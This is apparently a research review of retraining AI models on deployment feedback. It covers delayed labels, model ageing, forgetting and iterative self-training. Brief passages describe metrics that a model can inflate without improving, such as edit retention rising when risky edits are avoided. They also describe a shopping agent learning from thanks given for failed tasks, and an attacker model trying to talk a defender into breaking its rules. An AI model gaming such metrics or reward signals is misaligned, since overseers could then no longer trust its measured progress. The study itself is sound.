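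Other gains came from fixing faults, and a developer can fix each fault only once. V13 replied in the right language to 45% of messages in Hindi written with Latin letters. V14 did so for 90%, so later versions can gain at most 10 more percentage points. V13's 19.4% gain in depth may also include some recovery from V12's loss. Together, V12 and V13 raised depth by 16%.

Several of the measures can improve without the model doing anything better, because the model influences what they count. Engagement depth counts only people who were active at least once, so it rises if the least interested users leave. Edit retention counts only the edits Composer makes, so it rises if Composer asks questions instead of making risky edits and users keep a higher proportion of the rest. The published A/B results do not include the number of edits. Shorter delays could also have reduced users' complaints,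 even if the code was no better.

The largest gap in the inference is that more use did not clearly make the next round of training more productive. Meta already had more traffic than it could use in training, and extra conversations would have added little because the annotators' judgement was the scarce input. Tab's improvement reduced its feedback, since 21% fewer suggestions meant 21% fewer acceptances and rejections to learn from.

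Meta's gains did not speed up over time either. Depth rose by 29% over the first four rounds, which took 95 days, and by 35% over the last four, which took 151 days. The annualized growth factor fell from 2.6 to 2.1, although the difference is within the margin of error. The data fit a series of useful but separate improvements at least as well as they fit exponential growth.

### Later versions

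Meta's published results end with V15, released almost a year before the paper appeared. Cursor has released several models since its account of Composer's loop, but has published no further A/B results from live training. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a version of CursorBench where Composer 2 scored 52.2%, but much of the training behind that gain did not involve users. In early December 2026, Cursor's *Composer* page still listed version 2.5 as current and linked to the March account.

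Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano explained to Sequoia Capital why it plays a smaller part. Users give no feedback on a model they don't want to use, so the model must already be good before live training can start. Cursor first teaches it to reason and use tools in simulations, where a strange mistake wastes only computing time.

Cursor's users have also begun to influence larger models through a slower process. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the July release of Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. According to Cursor, the training data included trillions of tokens recording how programmers and agents work together. The slower process can teach a model much more because it is not limited to small corrections of behaviour the model already shows.

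Cursor describes other sources of improvement for the next two models. Its *Introducing Grok 4.6* credits a longer training run and examples that Grok 4.5 generated. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning, with more weight on problems that take many hours. The product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

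Longer tasks make a five-hour loop harder to maintain. Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten the interval between live updates while it worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it again as Composer took on longer tasks.

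## Experiments on late labels and ageing models

Advertising companies were training models on slow feedback long before ChatGPT. These models predict how likely a person is to click on an advert or buy the product, and they are retrained often because adverts, prices and tastes keep changing. A click can come within seconds, but a purchase can take up to a month, as Chapelle pointed out in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014).

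If a company trains on today's clicks today, it has to record everyone who hasn't bought yet as a non-buyer, and the model learns to predict too few sales. If it waits a month, the labels are correct but the model has learned nothing from the past month. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) describe the same dilemma at Twitter, which trained its advert models continuously and released a new version every ten minutes. They say that even a five-minute delay in updates could do serious damage, but give no figures.

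### How long to wait

A moderate wait can be better than either extreme, as Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, shows mathematically. Suppose a developer has T days to gather examples and waits W days before recording each label. The model's error, beyond what the best possible model would make, is then at most

A·e^(−2βW) + B/(1 − W/T)

The first term comes from wrong labels and shrinks as the wait grows, at a rate set by β. The second comes from having too few examples and grows with the wait, because fewer examples complete it before time runs out. With T = 30, β = 0.1, A = 0.10 and B = 0.01 (round numbers for illustration), the limit on the error is 0.11 with no wait, 0.025 with a 14-day wait and 0.061 with a 25-day wait.

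In Gaikwad's simulation, excess error also fell with waiting, from 0.068 with no wait to almost nothing at the best wait, then rose again. Real records from the advertising company Criteo confirm only the benefit of waiting. A model trained on labels from a short window scored about two points lower on AUC than one trained on the final labels, and the gap closed when the window reached 30 days. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer.) Waiting did no harm in this test because the records were a fixed set that already contained every label.

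In the same records, a developer who waits 12 hours after a click to see whether the person buys gets about 45% of the information that a 30-day wait would provide, by Gaikwad's measure.

### Estimating the purchases still to come

Chapelle's method uses recent clicks without treating them as final. It trains two models together. One predicts p, the probability that a person will ever buy, and the other predicts how long buyers take. If delays follow an exponential distribution, a fraction e^(−λt) of the eventual buyers have still not bought t days after clicking, where 1/λ is the average delay. For a person who hasn't bought after t days, the probability of a later purchase is

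q = p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

The numerator counts people who will buy but have not yet. The denominator also includes those who never will. The next table assumes that 10% of people who click eventually buy and that buyers take five days on average.

| Days since the click | Purchases so far per 1,000 clicks | Chance that a remaining person will still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 8.3% |
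| 5 | 63 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 86 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.03% |

After one day, 18 of the 1,000 people have bought. A model that counted the other 982 as non-buyers would put the purchase rate at 1.8%. Under the delay model, only 18.1% of purchases arrive by then, so the predicted final total is 18 divided by 0.181, or about 99 purchases, which is a rate of 9.9%.

In training, a purchase after d days has probability p·λ·e^(−λd), and a click with no purchase after t days has probability 1 − p + p·e^(−λt). The computer adjusts both models to make the recorded history as probable as possible. After training, the developer uses only the prediction of p.

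The corrected estimate is right on average, but it is less precise when made early. With 1,000 clicks, its 95% margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points after one day, compared with 1.9 after a month. Matching the month's precision after one day would take about six times as many clicks. A company with heavy traffic can therefore use the corrected estimate to shorten the retraining loop, while one with little traffic still has to wait.

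The method also depends on knowing the delay. If buyers in the example really took ten days on average, only 9.5 purchases would arrive on the first day, and the model would estimate a rate of 5.2% instead of 10%. In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) note that real delays are often not exponential and can follow a regular cycle. Their version learns the shape of the delay from the data, and it predicted purchases better than the exponential version on a real dataset.

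Twitter used a simpler correction for clicks. It recorded every advert as unclicked when it appeared, then added a second, positive record if a click came later. If people click on 100 of 1,000 adverts, the model trains on 1,000 negative records and 100 positive ones, so it learns a click rate of b = 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Calculating b/(1 − b) recovers the true rate of 10%. This correction needs no model of the delay, but it assumes that the number of clicks arriving now matches the number that the adverts appearing now will eventually receive. A campaign that started an hour ago has many negative records and few of its eventual clicks, so the correction would still underestimate its click rate.

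On Twitter's data, a neural network without the correction had 7.8% less prediction error than always guessing the average click rate. With the correction, the reduction was 13.6%, slightly more than the 12.1% from Chapelle's method. In live tests, Ktena and colleagues found that revenue per thousand advert requests was 55% higher than with uncorrected training. They warn that this measure can also rise if the system shows more adverts. On Criteo's public data, with a simpler model, neither correction made a significant difference.

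### Learning from each part of the delay

A more recent method divides the waiting period into windows. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, train a model with a separate output for each window. Each output predicts h, the probability of a purchase in that window if none has happened before. The probability of a purchase in any of B windows is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_B)

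For example, if the probabilities in four windows are 2%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the combined probability is 4.9%. The output for the first window can learn from very recent adverts because it needs only a short wait, while the output for the last window has to use older ones. The model also learns a second task, such as predicting clicks, that has more plentiful feedback.

On Criteo data with a 12-day limit, this model made 36.7% less error than guessing the average. A similar neural network that used only final labels made 28.9% less. Most of that gap came from a bias in the second network's training data. A purchase gave a final label immediately, but a non-purchase became final only after 12 days, so the recent data contained only buyers. As a result, the network overestimated the 4.9% purchase rate by more than three percentage points on average. When Tejera Vicente and colleagues shifted all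 its predictions by one constant, its error reduction also rose to 36.7%. That shift used labels that would not have been available in time, so a company could not have done quite as well. Still, the two networks were about equally good at telling likely buyers from unlikely ones.

Dividing the delay into windows helped much less on data from two clients of a marketing company. Purchases followed quickly in that data, so fewer than 1% of the training examples still lacked a label.

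Almost all the models in this research predict a yes-or-no outcome. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) extends the work to predicting how much people spend after a click. Feedback on an AI agent's work is more like an amount than a yes or no, since a report or a program can be partly right.

### How quickly models go out of date

A model trained on correct labels still ages. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) found in *A Practical Incremental Method to Train Deep CTR Models* that AUC fell by 0.66% when Huawei stopped updating a model in its app store for five days.

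The decline can be slower. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, tested a model for a large advert-bidding system with gaps of zero to four days between its newest training data and the test. The model's advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points with each extra day. They kept each user's browsing history up to date throughout, so the loss came from the ageing weights alone. One day's loss is small by their standards, since they count a difference of 0.1% as statistically significant on their main test.

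The model is now fine-tuned every day on the latest three days of data. Data preparation, training and deployment leave it one to two days behind events. The release interval is one day, but the loop time is one to two days.

On other data, models age within an hour. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, compared models updated every ten minutes with models that were not updated. Over one hour, the average AUC of the models without updates was lower by 0.19% on Avazu's advertising data, 2.24% on Criteo's and 1.29% on ByteDance's. The Criteo loss in an hour is more than three times Huawei's loss in five days. This comparison is rough because the experiments differ in both method and data, but no single retraining interval would suit all of these systems.

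Such small percentages matter commercially. Yu and colleagues cite results from ByteDance and Tencent in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

At this speed, moving the new weights becomes a bottleneck. The largest recommendation models take up about 200 terabytes, and more than 10% of the stored values can change in ten minutes. Sending that 10%, or 20 terabytes, over a standard data-centre link takes over 26 minutes, so the next update would be due before the previous one had arrived. LiveUpdate, a system built by Yu and colleagues, avoids the transfer by training small additions to the model on idle processors in the machines that serve users. It scored 0.09% to 0.20% higher than ordinary ten-minute updates. Its lead began to shrink after about 45 minutes as small errors accumulated, and a full update every hour restored it.

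Training only on fresh data can also make a model worse. *An Incremental Learning framework for Large-scale CTR Prediction* (Katsileros, Mandilaras and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at this by Taboola, which recommends articles and adverts on other companies' websites. Revenue fell because the model forgot older patterns. Taboola then trained a "teacher" model once a day on two weeks of data, and a "student" model every four hours that learned from new clicks while imitating the teacher. The student took 12 minutes to train instead of two and a half hours, and revenue rose by 0.61%. The four-hourly updates still depend on the daily training, just as LiveUpdate's quick changes depend on an hourly full update.

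### When only the training gets faster

LinkedIn measured how much time it could save in its update process by training faster. In *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems*, Ouyang, Shi and colleagues (2021) replaced full retraining on 14 days of data with updates on the latest six hours. To limit forgetting, their method penalizes changes to the weights that the older data had determined most precisely. The next table gives the average time for each stage over ten runs of a model that recommends jobs.

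| Stage | Full retraining | Update only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 3.87 hours | 4.38 hours | +13% |
| Training | 4.83 hours | 1.39 hours | −71% |
| Deployment | 0.67 hours | 0.72 hours | +7% |
| Total | 9.37 hours | 6.49 hours | −31% |

The small increases in preparation and deployment are within normal variation. Training took 52% of the original process time, so even instant training could have saved at most that much. After the change, data preparation took 67% of the process time, and halving it would have saved more time than eliminating the remaining training.

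These times don't include the wait for data. Each update covers six hours of events and takes six and a half hours to process, so an event is between six and a half and twelve and a half hours old when the new model goes live. LinkedIn repeats the full training after every 16 updates because accuracy began to decline after about 15.

The faster process made no significant difference to revenue in an A/B test. LinkedIn saved computing time, but this test provides no evidence that the shorter loop improved the recommendations.

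### Freshness and ability

These experiments mostly measure how well a model keeps up with a changing world, which is different from how able it is. Let F be the score a model would have if its training data were completely up to date, s the loss per day of age and a the average age of its data in days. Then its score is

F − s·a

Retraining more often reduces a. This raises the score once, by at most s·a, because data cannot be less than zero days old. The score can keep growing only if F rises.

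Ploshkin and colleagues' figures imply that with a one-day lag and a new version every three days, the data would be 2.5 days old on average, causing a loss of 0.125 percentage points. Daily versions would reduce the loss to 0.075 points, and instant updates would remove it. Their new model design, which compares each advert directly with a compressed history of the user's behaviour and also learns from a larger model, reduced prediction error by 0.81%, about eleven times the gain from moving from daily to instant updates.

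Taboola's results also suggest that much of the benefit comes from keeping the model current with new content. Katsileros and colleagues report consistent gains on newly introduced articles and adverts, which would be missing from older training data. Training on clicks on a new story does not make the model better at predicting clicks in general.

A developer can find out why a new version does better than an old one by testing both on the same past period, using examples that neither saw in training. If the new version is better only on this week's traffic, it has mainly caught up with recent events. If it is also better on last month's, it may have learned something more general. The comparison is fair only if both versions have had equal amounts of training.

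A language model's knowledge of a new software library goes out of date, while its skill at finding the cause of a bug should last much longer. The model can learn both from deployment data. A shorter retraining loop would raise its score on a benchmark full of questions about recent events even if its reasoning never improved.

Data can also go out of date because the model itself has changed, which may be part of why Meta's reward models aged. This would continue even if users and the world stopped changing. A short retraining loop is more valuable here because it can correct the current model's mistakes, and those corrections may last.

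### Feedback on longer tasks

A click takes seconds, but an AI agent may work for hours or days before anyone can judge the result, so Cursor expects its one-hour feedback to slow.

The next table shows how long agents working around the clock would take to finish 10,000 tasks. The last column assumes that a developer uses 10,000 agents, waits for all the results and then spends five hours training, testing and releasing the next version.

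| Length of task | Time with 1,000 agents | Time with 10,000 agents | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,723 |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 1 hour | 1,460 |
| 8 hours | 3.3 days | 8 hours | 674 |
| 5 days | 50 days | 5 days | 70 |

With a million agents, the five-day tasks would still take five days. Even if the developer's own five hours of work became instant, the number of rounds would rise only from 70 to 73.

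A developer that starts training before all tasks have finished can repeat the mistake in the Criteo data. Suppose half of an agent's tasks take one day and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half take five days and succeed 50% of the time. After two days, the finished tasks have a 90% success rate, although the true rate across all tasks is 70%. The training data would also contain no long tasks, which the agent most needs to practise.

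Dividing the delay into windows could help. For a five-day task, the developer could estimate the chance of failure on each day. If that chance is 10% a day, the agent succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The developer can use results from the first day to improve the model the next morning. But results from the fifth day come from a version that started the task at least five days ago, and a newer version may reach the fifth day having done different work on the first four. This is less of a problem in advertising, because how long a person takes to buy a pair of shoes depends little on which version of the model chose the advert.

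Expert judgement adds a further delay. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 labels and has 100 experts. If the experts are judging chat replies at two minutes each, they would need a little over three hours. If each item is a day's worth of programming and takes an hour to judge, they would need two and a half working weeks. If each item is a long project and takes an eight-hour day to review, they would need 20 weeks. The developer can shorten this by hiring more experts, or by having one person judge each item instead of three where that is accurate enough.

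Gaikwad analyses which tasks an expert should label early when a developer can get early labels for only some of them. The rule scores each task by multiplying how much plausible models disagree about the result by the probability that the ordinary label will arrive late. Disagreement is the share of models that predict success times the share that predict failure, so it is at most 0.25. If models are evenly split on a task and its result has an 80% chance of being late, the task scores 0.20. If they are split 90 to 10 on another task and its result is almost certain to be late, that task scores about 0.09, so the expert should review the first one. In simulations, this rule beat random choice and choice by either factor alone, whatever the number of labels. However, the simulated labels were yes-or-no answers, and an expert's view of unfinished work may differ from the eventual outcome.

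Robots that learn from their own runs in deployment face a similar limit. If an attempt takes three minutes, including resetting the scene, one robot needs 50 hours for 1,000 attempts and 20 robots need two and a half hours. A camera can show immediately whether a robot has folded a towel, but nobody can tell for months whether a repair will last. The robot's own runs have the advantage of being on-policy, so they include the awkward situations its mistakes create. A developer can run a software agent many times from the same starting point, which is much harder with a robot that handles cloth or food. Simulation removes some of the waiting if it is accurate enough.

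### How long an A/B test needs

Even after the feedback arrives, a developer may need a long test to detect a small improvement. Let p be the success rate of the old version and δ the difference to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each group in an A/B test needs about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / δ²

tasks. For a 1% relative improvement, δ = 0.01p, so the formula becomes

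n = 157,000 × (1 − p) / p

The next table applies this to three success rates, with one task per user.

| Success rate of the old version | Users in each group | Days with 100,000 new users a day in each group | Days with 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.98 million | 30 | 2,980 |
| 50% | 157,000 | 1.6 | 157 |
| 80% | 39,000 | 0.4 | 39 |

The time a task takes adds to this. With five-day tasks and a 50% success rate, the larger product would need 6.6 days instead of 1.6. Several tasks from one user provide less information than the same number from different users, because one person's tasks tend to be similar. In a test shorter than a week, a difference between weekdays and weekends can also look like an effect of the model.

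If an expert spent an hour judging each result, testing at a 50% success rate would take 314,000 hours across the two groups, or a year's work for about 157 people. Developers testing such small improvements therefore have to rely on automatic checks or users' reactions.

Advertising tests show the same pattern. Ploshkin and colleagues confirmed their new design in only seven days. It raised clicks by 2.96% and the value of sales to advertisers by 4.65%. Each group received 6% of about 100,000 requests a second, or about 3.6 billion over the week. The test that measured Taboola's 0.61% revenue gain lasted about two months, and an earlier test that measured gains between 0.53% and 0.85% lasted about six months.

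A developer can save time by testing several rounds together. Five rounds that each add 1% make a combined difference of 5.1%, which takes about one twenty-sixth as many users to detect as a single 1% gain. At a 50% success rate and 1,000 users a day in each group, the combined test would take six days, compared with 157 for a single round. But if one of the five rounds did harm, the combined result could still look like an improvement.

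## Experiments on updating language models during use

Unlike an advertising model, which does one job that its developer can measure by counting clicks, a language model does many jobs with the same weights, so an update that improves one skill can damage another. Since late 2025, several research groups have repeatedly retrained language models on records of their own use and measured the results. Most of these models are small, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and most of the "users" are programs or other language models.

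Many of the experiments use Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers usually leave a model's original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. An adapter is quick to train and easy to replace.

### Why new training erases old skills

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of catastrophic forgetting to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. Training a model on biology questions changes whichever weights reduce its errors in biology. Some of those weights also help it answer finance questions, and nothing in the biology data penalizes getting worse at finance.

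*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures the damage by training a model on K tasks in order. If R(i, j) is the score on task j after training on task i, the average change on the earlier tasks, called backward transfer, is

BWT = average of R(K, j) − R(j, j) for j = 1 to K − 1

Suppose a model scores 80% on the first task and 70% on the second just after learning each. After it learns a third task, those scores fall to 50% and 66%. The changes are −30 and −4 points, so backward transfer, their average, is −17 points. The measure doesn't capture damage to abilities outside the K tasks.

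One remedy is replay, which mixes old training material with the new. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model's retention of its first task after five later updates was 84.8% with replay and 19.3% without it. But the model still learned less with replay than when it trained on all the material at once. It recalled 61.2% of 3,000 facts after training on them together, and 31.0% after learning them in sequence with replay. Without replay, it recalled about a fifth as many as after joint training.

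On-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself, also helps. It mostly changes how often the model gives answers it was already likely to give, whereas off-policy training, in which the model copies text from another source, can require larger changes. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared the two over two rounds of training on a game. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, stayed close to its starting level with on-policy training but fell clearly with off-policy training. The off-policy model also played the game less well.

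A third remedy is to change few weights. According to *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), training a LoRA adapter causes less forgetting than training all of a model's weights, but the model also learns less. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a long series of updates also affects how well a model can learn later.

### Learning without human labels

Meta's annotators had to label new conversations in every round. Dong and colleagues' method, Online Experiential Learning, needs no annotators and no reward model. They tested it on two text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban the player pushes a box to a target. Each round has four steps:

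1. The deployed model plays the game, which replies in words, for example that a move hit a wall.
2. The model reads 15 to 50 of these sessions one after another and adds general lessons to a growing list.
3. The researchers show two copies of the model positions from further sessions. One copy, the teacher, has the lessons in its input, and the other, the student, does not. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's.
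4. The student, which no longer needs the list, replaces the deployed model and plays new games.

In the first round, a model with 1.7 billion weights raised its success rate in Frozen Lake from 7.3% to 23.8% with the lessons in its input, and to 31.1% after training. In Sokoban, a model with 4 billion weights improved from 7.5% to 21.4%, but reached only 7.8% when the researchers used its raw sessions instead of the written lessons.

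The smaller model improved less when it learned from the larger model's lessons than from its own, reaching 22.7% in Frozen Lake compared with 31.1%. A developer using this method therefore can't save much time by reusing another model's lessons, because each version has to play before it can learn. Dong and colleagues ran two or three rounds and report further gains in each, but they plot the later results without giving exact figures. By the third round, the smaller model's answers in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter.

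People's comments are harder to interpret than feedback from a game, because a person may correct a fact, ask for an analogy and request an unrelated poem in one message. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the original model split each message into separate points and sort them. Their system, SLIFT, trains one adapter on requirements that any correct answer must meet, such as getting the fact right. A second adapter learns when an answer would benefit from an optional improvement, such as the analogy. SLIFT does not train on unrelated requests, such as the poem.

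Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 15,000 exchanges between real people and other chatbots. In one round of training, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 82.6% to 86.4%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, barely changed, from 62.32% to 62.15%.

They also asked a language model to judge whether each user's first piece of feedback was relevant, specific and possible to act on. It judged the feedback fully usable in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. A developer who plans a retraining loop around simulated users could therefore overestimate the amount of usable feedback from real users by about a factor of two.

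### Updating a model in service

Fallah and colleagues go further and replace the weights while an agent is still working. In CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), one processor runs the agent while a second trains an adapter on the agent's recent sessions. The software loads each update into the running agent as soon as it is ready.

In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (the defender) had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model (the attacker) tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. A program checked whether the defender had followed the rules, so feedback took almost no time. The defender worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved a checkpoint after each group.

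The agent can attempt each scenario only once, so new data is scarce. CLaaS makes up for this by using each session for several updates. Reused sessions are no longer fully on-policy, and the training formula corrects for this with the ratio

ρ = probability of the answer under the current version / its probability under the version that wrote it

If the old version gave a successful answer with probability 20% and the current version would give it with probability 30%, ρ is 1.5. If the formula caps ρ at 1.2, it stops rewarding increases in that answer's probability above 24%. This prevents one old success from changing the model too much.

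The correction stops working when sessions are too old. With one training method, REINFORCE++, results improved as the researchers raised the limit on a session's age from one update to 25, but training became unstable at 50. A developer can therefore use replay to get more from scarce feedback, but must still collect new sessions regularly.

The next table compares three training methods against a model that had past examples in its input. In self-distillation, as in Dong and colleagues' method, the model learns from a copy of itself that was given the feedback.

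| Method | Score on scenarios not yet used in training | Loss on earlier scenarios | Final score on all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the input | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had already trained on, so the 61.2% is better evidence of general learning. Spread evenly over the five groups, the rise from 27.2% to 75.2% would be a compound gain of 23% per group. But Fallah and colleagues report that self-distillation did very well on unseen scenarios after the first group, so much of the gain probably came early. All these figures concern one task and do not show whether the model became worse at others, such as mathematics.

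One experiment did update a deployed model for real users. In *Interactive Training*, Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025) put a model online that imitates a computer's operating system by generating the next image of the screen. Over 14 days, they collected 746 recordings of people using it and added them to an ongoing training run, uploading new checkpoints as the run continued. The model improved at common actions such as opening a browser or creating a folder, but they showed this with examples and did not measure the gain. Because the model generates images, the experiment is also weak evidence about forgetting in language models.

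### When notes are enough

Storing lessons as notes avoids the wait for training, but notes don't always help. In the CLaaS experiment, the model did slightly worse with past examples in its input than with no learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* examines the choice between notes and training by comparing eight methods in four situations, mostly on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3.

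| What changes | Test | Updating the instructions | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Quick gains in finance, almost all lost after biology | Self-distillation kept all three scores at or above their starting levels |
| Some facts | Four monthly copies of Wikipedia | Learned the most new facts but damaged unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning adapted best without damaging unchanged facts; self-distillation damaged them |
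| Weak patterns over time | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015–2020 | Became worse at predicting later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years; reinforcement learning became worse |
| The results of the agent's own actions | Chains of tasks in an imitation of Gmail | Success on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success rose from 0% to 40.0% |

Notes worked well in the Gmail tasks, where the same procedures stayed useful. The two figures in that row are not directly comparable, because the notes were used with a 32-billion-weight model and the training with an 8-billion-weight one. The smaller model also learned from a stronger model's successful attempts rather than its own.

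Notes can also cause forgetting. In the Wikipedia test, software rewrote the model's instructions to improve its score on changed facts, without checking its score on unchanged facts. The score for changed facts reached 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of any method, but the score for unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. As with weight updates, this happened because nothing in the new material penalized forgetting.

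The paper concludes that instructions alone are not enough in most of these situations, and that no single method handles all of them. Training is not always better. On the benchmark Li and colleagues used, all six memory and retrieval systems scored below the unmodified model on average, and so did two standard ways of training the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that reusing past experience saves an agent from repeating exploration, but can also lead it to skip checks that the current task needs.

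A developer can combine the two approaches by first putting lessons in the model's input and later training them into its weights. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, longer lists of lessons helped until the input became crowded. Training the lessons into the weights then made room for new ones.

### What happens in later rounds

A large first gain doesn't show that growth will compound. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures for successive rounds. The researchers gave a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters 1,000 puzzles in each of three domains: rearranging blocks, planning the work of Mars rovers, and Sokoban. A program discarded the plans that failed, standing in for users who share only answers that work. For each solved puzzle, the researchers kept the shortest plan that any generation had found. They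 then trained the next generation from the original model on this growing collection. Old solutions stay in the training data, which limits forgetting.

The next table shows how many puzzles each generation solved on average over three runs, with the change from the previous generation.

| Generation | Blocksworld | Rovers | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 41.0 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 109.6 (+111%) | 131.0 (+220%) | 58.0 (+78%) |
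| 2 | 132.0 (+20%) | 201.0 (+53%) | 72.6 (+25%) |
| 3 | 148.6 (+13%) | 206.6 (+3%) | 80.0 (+10%) |
| 4 | 142.0 (−4%) | 192.3 (−7%) | 93.7 (+17%) |
| 5 | 154.0 (+8%) | 205.6 (+7%) | 96.6 (+3%) |

The first gain in Blocksworld could not have repeated in every round, because the fifth generation would then have solved more than 2,100 puzzles and there were only 1,000. But progress slowed when about 85% of the puzzles were still unsolved, so the model had not run out of puzzles. The remaining ones were probably harder, though, and solving ten of them may take more skill than solving the first ten. Corrêa and colleagues ran up to ten generations and saw smaller improvements after the fifth, but no collapse.

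The test puzzles were the same ones that supplied the training data, so memorization could have raised the models' scores. Two results suggest that the models did more than memorize. The fifth generation trained on correct plans for 356 Blocksworld puzzles but solved only 154. It also found many plans of up to 35 steps, while the original model's plans mostly had no more than 20.

Selection was essential. When the researchers also trained on failed plans, the number of solved Blocksworld puzzles peaked at 84.3 in the third generation and fell to 79.3 by the fifth. Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on selected answers is a form of reinforcement learning. In the basic method, REINFORCE, each answer y changes the weights in proportion to

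R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

where R is the reward, π(y) is the model's probability of giving that answer, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make it more likely. If R is 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one, discarded answers drop out. What remains has the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers.

When people choose which AI answers to publish, their choices can unknowingly act as a reward signal for later models trained on that text. Corrêa and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web text from after GPT-3's release, some of which GPT-3 had helped to write. A deployment loop can exist even if no developer has planned one and nobody has checked what it rewards.

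Li and colleagues' two rounds of training show a similar decline. They split the training tasks in half, trained on feedback from the first half, deployed the new model on the second half and trained again. A language model simulated the user. The next table gives average scores on the same test, where the original 8-billion-weight model scored 49.17. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used all the tasks in one round.

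| Method | After the first half | After the second half | All tasks in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rewritten answers | 49.75 | 50.08 | 48.63 |
| Self-distillation from whole comments | 50.05 | 50.55 | 49.56 |
| SLIFT, first adapter only | 52.72 | 54.34 | 51.88 |
| SLIFT | 53.08 | 54.86 | 55.85 |

SLIFT gained 8.0% in the first round and 3.4% in the second. For every method, the second gain was roughly half the first. The results don't clearly show that two short rounds are better than one long one. Full SLIFT did slightly better with all the tasks at once. The other three methods did better in two rounds, but they were already ahead after the first half of the tasks, before there was any feedback on the updated model, so some other difference between the experiments must explain at least part of their lead.

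### A year of nightly updates

Kongsilp ran much longer experiments, in which a model updated itself every night for up to a year. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated store. Each night, the computer trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted, along with recent examples from earlier nights. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 tasks it had never practised.

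When the judge knew the true result of each purchase, the score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and then stopped rising. One run continued for a year and scored 64 on day 14 and 61 on day 365.

According to the logs, the score rose because the model learned to finish purchases. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of tests and usually ran out of steps in the rest. Two weeks later, it bought something in 99% of them. It did not learn to choose better products, as the average purchase scored 67 before training and 63 afterwards. The overall score therefore rose from about 0.19 × 67 = 13 to about 0.99 × 63 = 62. Like several of Meta's improvements, this one came from fixing a fault, which a developer can do only once.

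Without the true results, the gains reversed. In five runs, the model judged its own attempts after receiving a simulated user's replies. Its score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Kongsilp tried lowering the learning rate over time and freezing old adapters before adding new ones, but the score still fell within two weeks. Both measures protect what the model has already learned, but the score fell because what it learned next was wrong.

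A separate model that only read users' reactions did better, but in three of five runs it counted failed attempts as successes when users gave warm thanks, and the shopping model collapsed after the first night's training. A stricter version that ignored unclear reactions kept four of five runs between 53 and 60 for two weeks. By day 60, those runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, with lessons that were still mostly correct but too few in number.

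Kongsilp also tested models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights in customer service, where the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had changed a booking. About 80% of the lessons drawn from the customers' reactions came from failed tasks for which they had thanked the agent. Even training on the true results lowered the overall score, and Kongsilp suspects that practising an uneven mix of tasks narrowed the model's skills.

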